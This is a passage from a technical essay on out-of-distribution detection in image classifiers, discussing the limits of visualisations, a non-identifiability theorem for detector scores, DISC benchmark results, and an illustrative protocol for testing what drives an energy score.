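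A picture made by maximisation shows where a function is highest but reveals little about its values elsewhere. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{100}$ have the same minimum and maximum, at the same places, but at $x=0.9$ their values are 0.9 and about 0.00003. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for a neural network about which nothing else is known, no rule for predicting its other values from only the lowest and highest points and their values can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. Knowing that the function changes slowly helps somewhat.

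The theorem rules out a guarantee but still allows good guesses in practice, and Fel and colleagues' participants predicted better with some pictures than with others. The theorem also covers only one best and one worst image, while guided samples at several strengths provide more information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

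### What a single number cannot identify

The cause of a rejection is hard to infer from the score alone, without pictures. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five kinds of foreign data for CIFAR-10: adversarially altered images, mirrored images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. Each kind shifted the scores away from the in-distribution ones, but the histograms of the different kinds overlapped heavily.

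They then trained a small network to predict the kind of data from the score alone. Their own method, DISC, replaces the score with many measurements. It adds noise to an image at several levels, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by their pixels, structure, texture and frequencies. The table gives percentages. Guessing among five equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time.

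| Input | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, kind named correctly | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, kind named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 82.6 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 20.2 |
| Energy | 81.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 19.0 |
| All baseline scores together | – | 70.8 | – | 33.7 |
| DISC | 82.6 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined ordinary scores do almost as well as DISC, so most of the gain there comes from using more than one score. DISC does much better on ImageNet, but softmax and energy could hardly detect the foreign images in that test, let alone sort them. The network also needs labelled examples of every kind, and it may recognise which dataset an image comes from without identifying what makes the image unusual.

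Jaziri and colleagues add a non-identifiability theorem. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data and $S$ any score. Suppose that, over some range of scores with positive probability, images with the same score are not all identical. Then there are two distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, different from $P$ and from each other, for which

$$P(S(X)\in B) = Q_1(S(X)\in B) = Q_2(S(X)\in B)$$

for every set of scores $B$. A test that uses only the score therefore rejects data from $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ exactly as often as it wrongly rejects in-distribution data.

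The proof changes the mixture of images at each score but keeps their number the same. Suppose half of the images with a score of 5 are horses and half are ships. At that score, $Q_1$ could have one horse for every three ships, and $Q_2$ three horses for every ship. Changing the mixture in the same way at other scores leaves all three histograms identical, so no number of scores can distinguish the collections.

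In the theorem, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the same images as $P$ in different proportions, so it doesn't show that butterflies and digits must have the same scores. The overlap between their scores is an experimental finding. The theorem isn't needed to show the limit for a single rejection, because if an inked lesion and a blurred one both score 3.2, no rule based only on that score can identify the inked one.

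This weakens one way of validating the pictures, because guided images can have exactly the same scores as real in-distribution photographs and still show different things, or the same things in the wrong proportions. It does not prevent visualisation, which uses the image and the whole function $S$, not just one of its values.

### A protocol for one detector

Judging by Choi and colleagues' concepts, an animal classifier's energy score depends partly on the wavy surface of the sea. A testable version of this claim is that the water in a photograph of an animal raises the score beyond what the animal contributes. The quantities below are illustrative.

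1. Rescale the energy score to unit variance on held-out in-distribution photographs. Decide in advance on the smallest effect that would support the claim, say 0.2 standard deviations.
2. Choose 200 noise seeds and a broad prompt that leaves the surroundings open, such as "a photograph of an animal". Generate one image per seed without guidance, and then one at each of three guidance strengths.
3. Repeat the guided runs from the same seeds with an untrained copy of the network, and again with the Mahalanobis score on the trained one. Match the strengths by how far each score rises. Then repeat the unguided and energy-guided runs with a second generator.
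4. Ask people who don't know how each image was made to record whether it shows open water. For each seed, compare the guided image with the unguided one.
5. Crop the guided images slightly, add faint noise and score them again. If the rise in score disappears, it came from a fragile pattern and not from anything a viewer can see.
6. Take 200 held-out photographs of animals in water and make two edited copies of each. One replaces the water with other water, and the other replaces it with land or a plain backdrop. Vary the replacements so that no single background decides the result.
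7. Show guided pictures to one group of people, high-scoring real photographs to another and nothing to a third. Ask all three groups which of the two edited copies scores higher.

Suppose water appears in 30 of the 200 unguided images and 90 of the guided ones, with 66 seeds gaining water and six losing it. If guidance from the untrained network produces water in only 32 images, the increase depends on what the network learned. The water could still have appeared alongside something else that raises the score, as grass appeared alongside horses.

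We can settle that question with the edited photographs. The effect of water on the detector's score is the average score of the copies with new water minus the average for the copies without any. Both sets had the same kind of editing, so traces of the editing should largely cancel. If the effect is large but guidance added no water, the detector uses water and the visualisation failed to show it.

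If the effect is 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11, the whole interval lies below the minimum of 0.2. That refutes the claim, even if every guided picture shows the sea. An interval from −0.1 to 0.4 would leave the claim undecided, and more photographs would be needed to test it.
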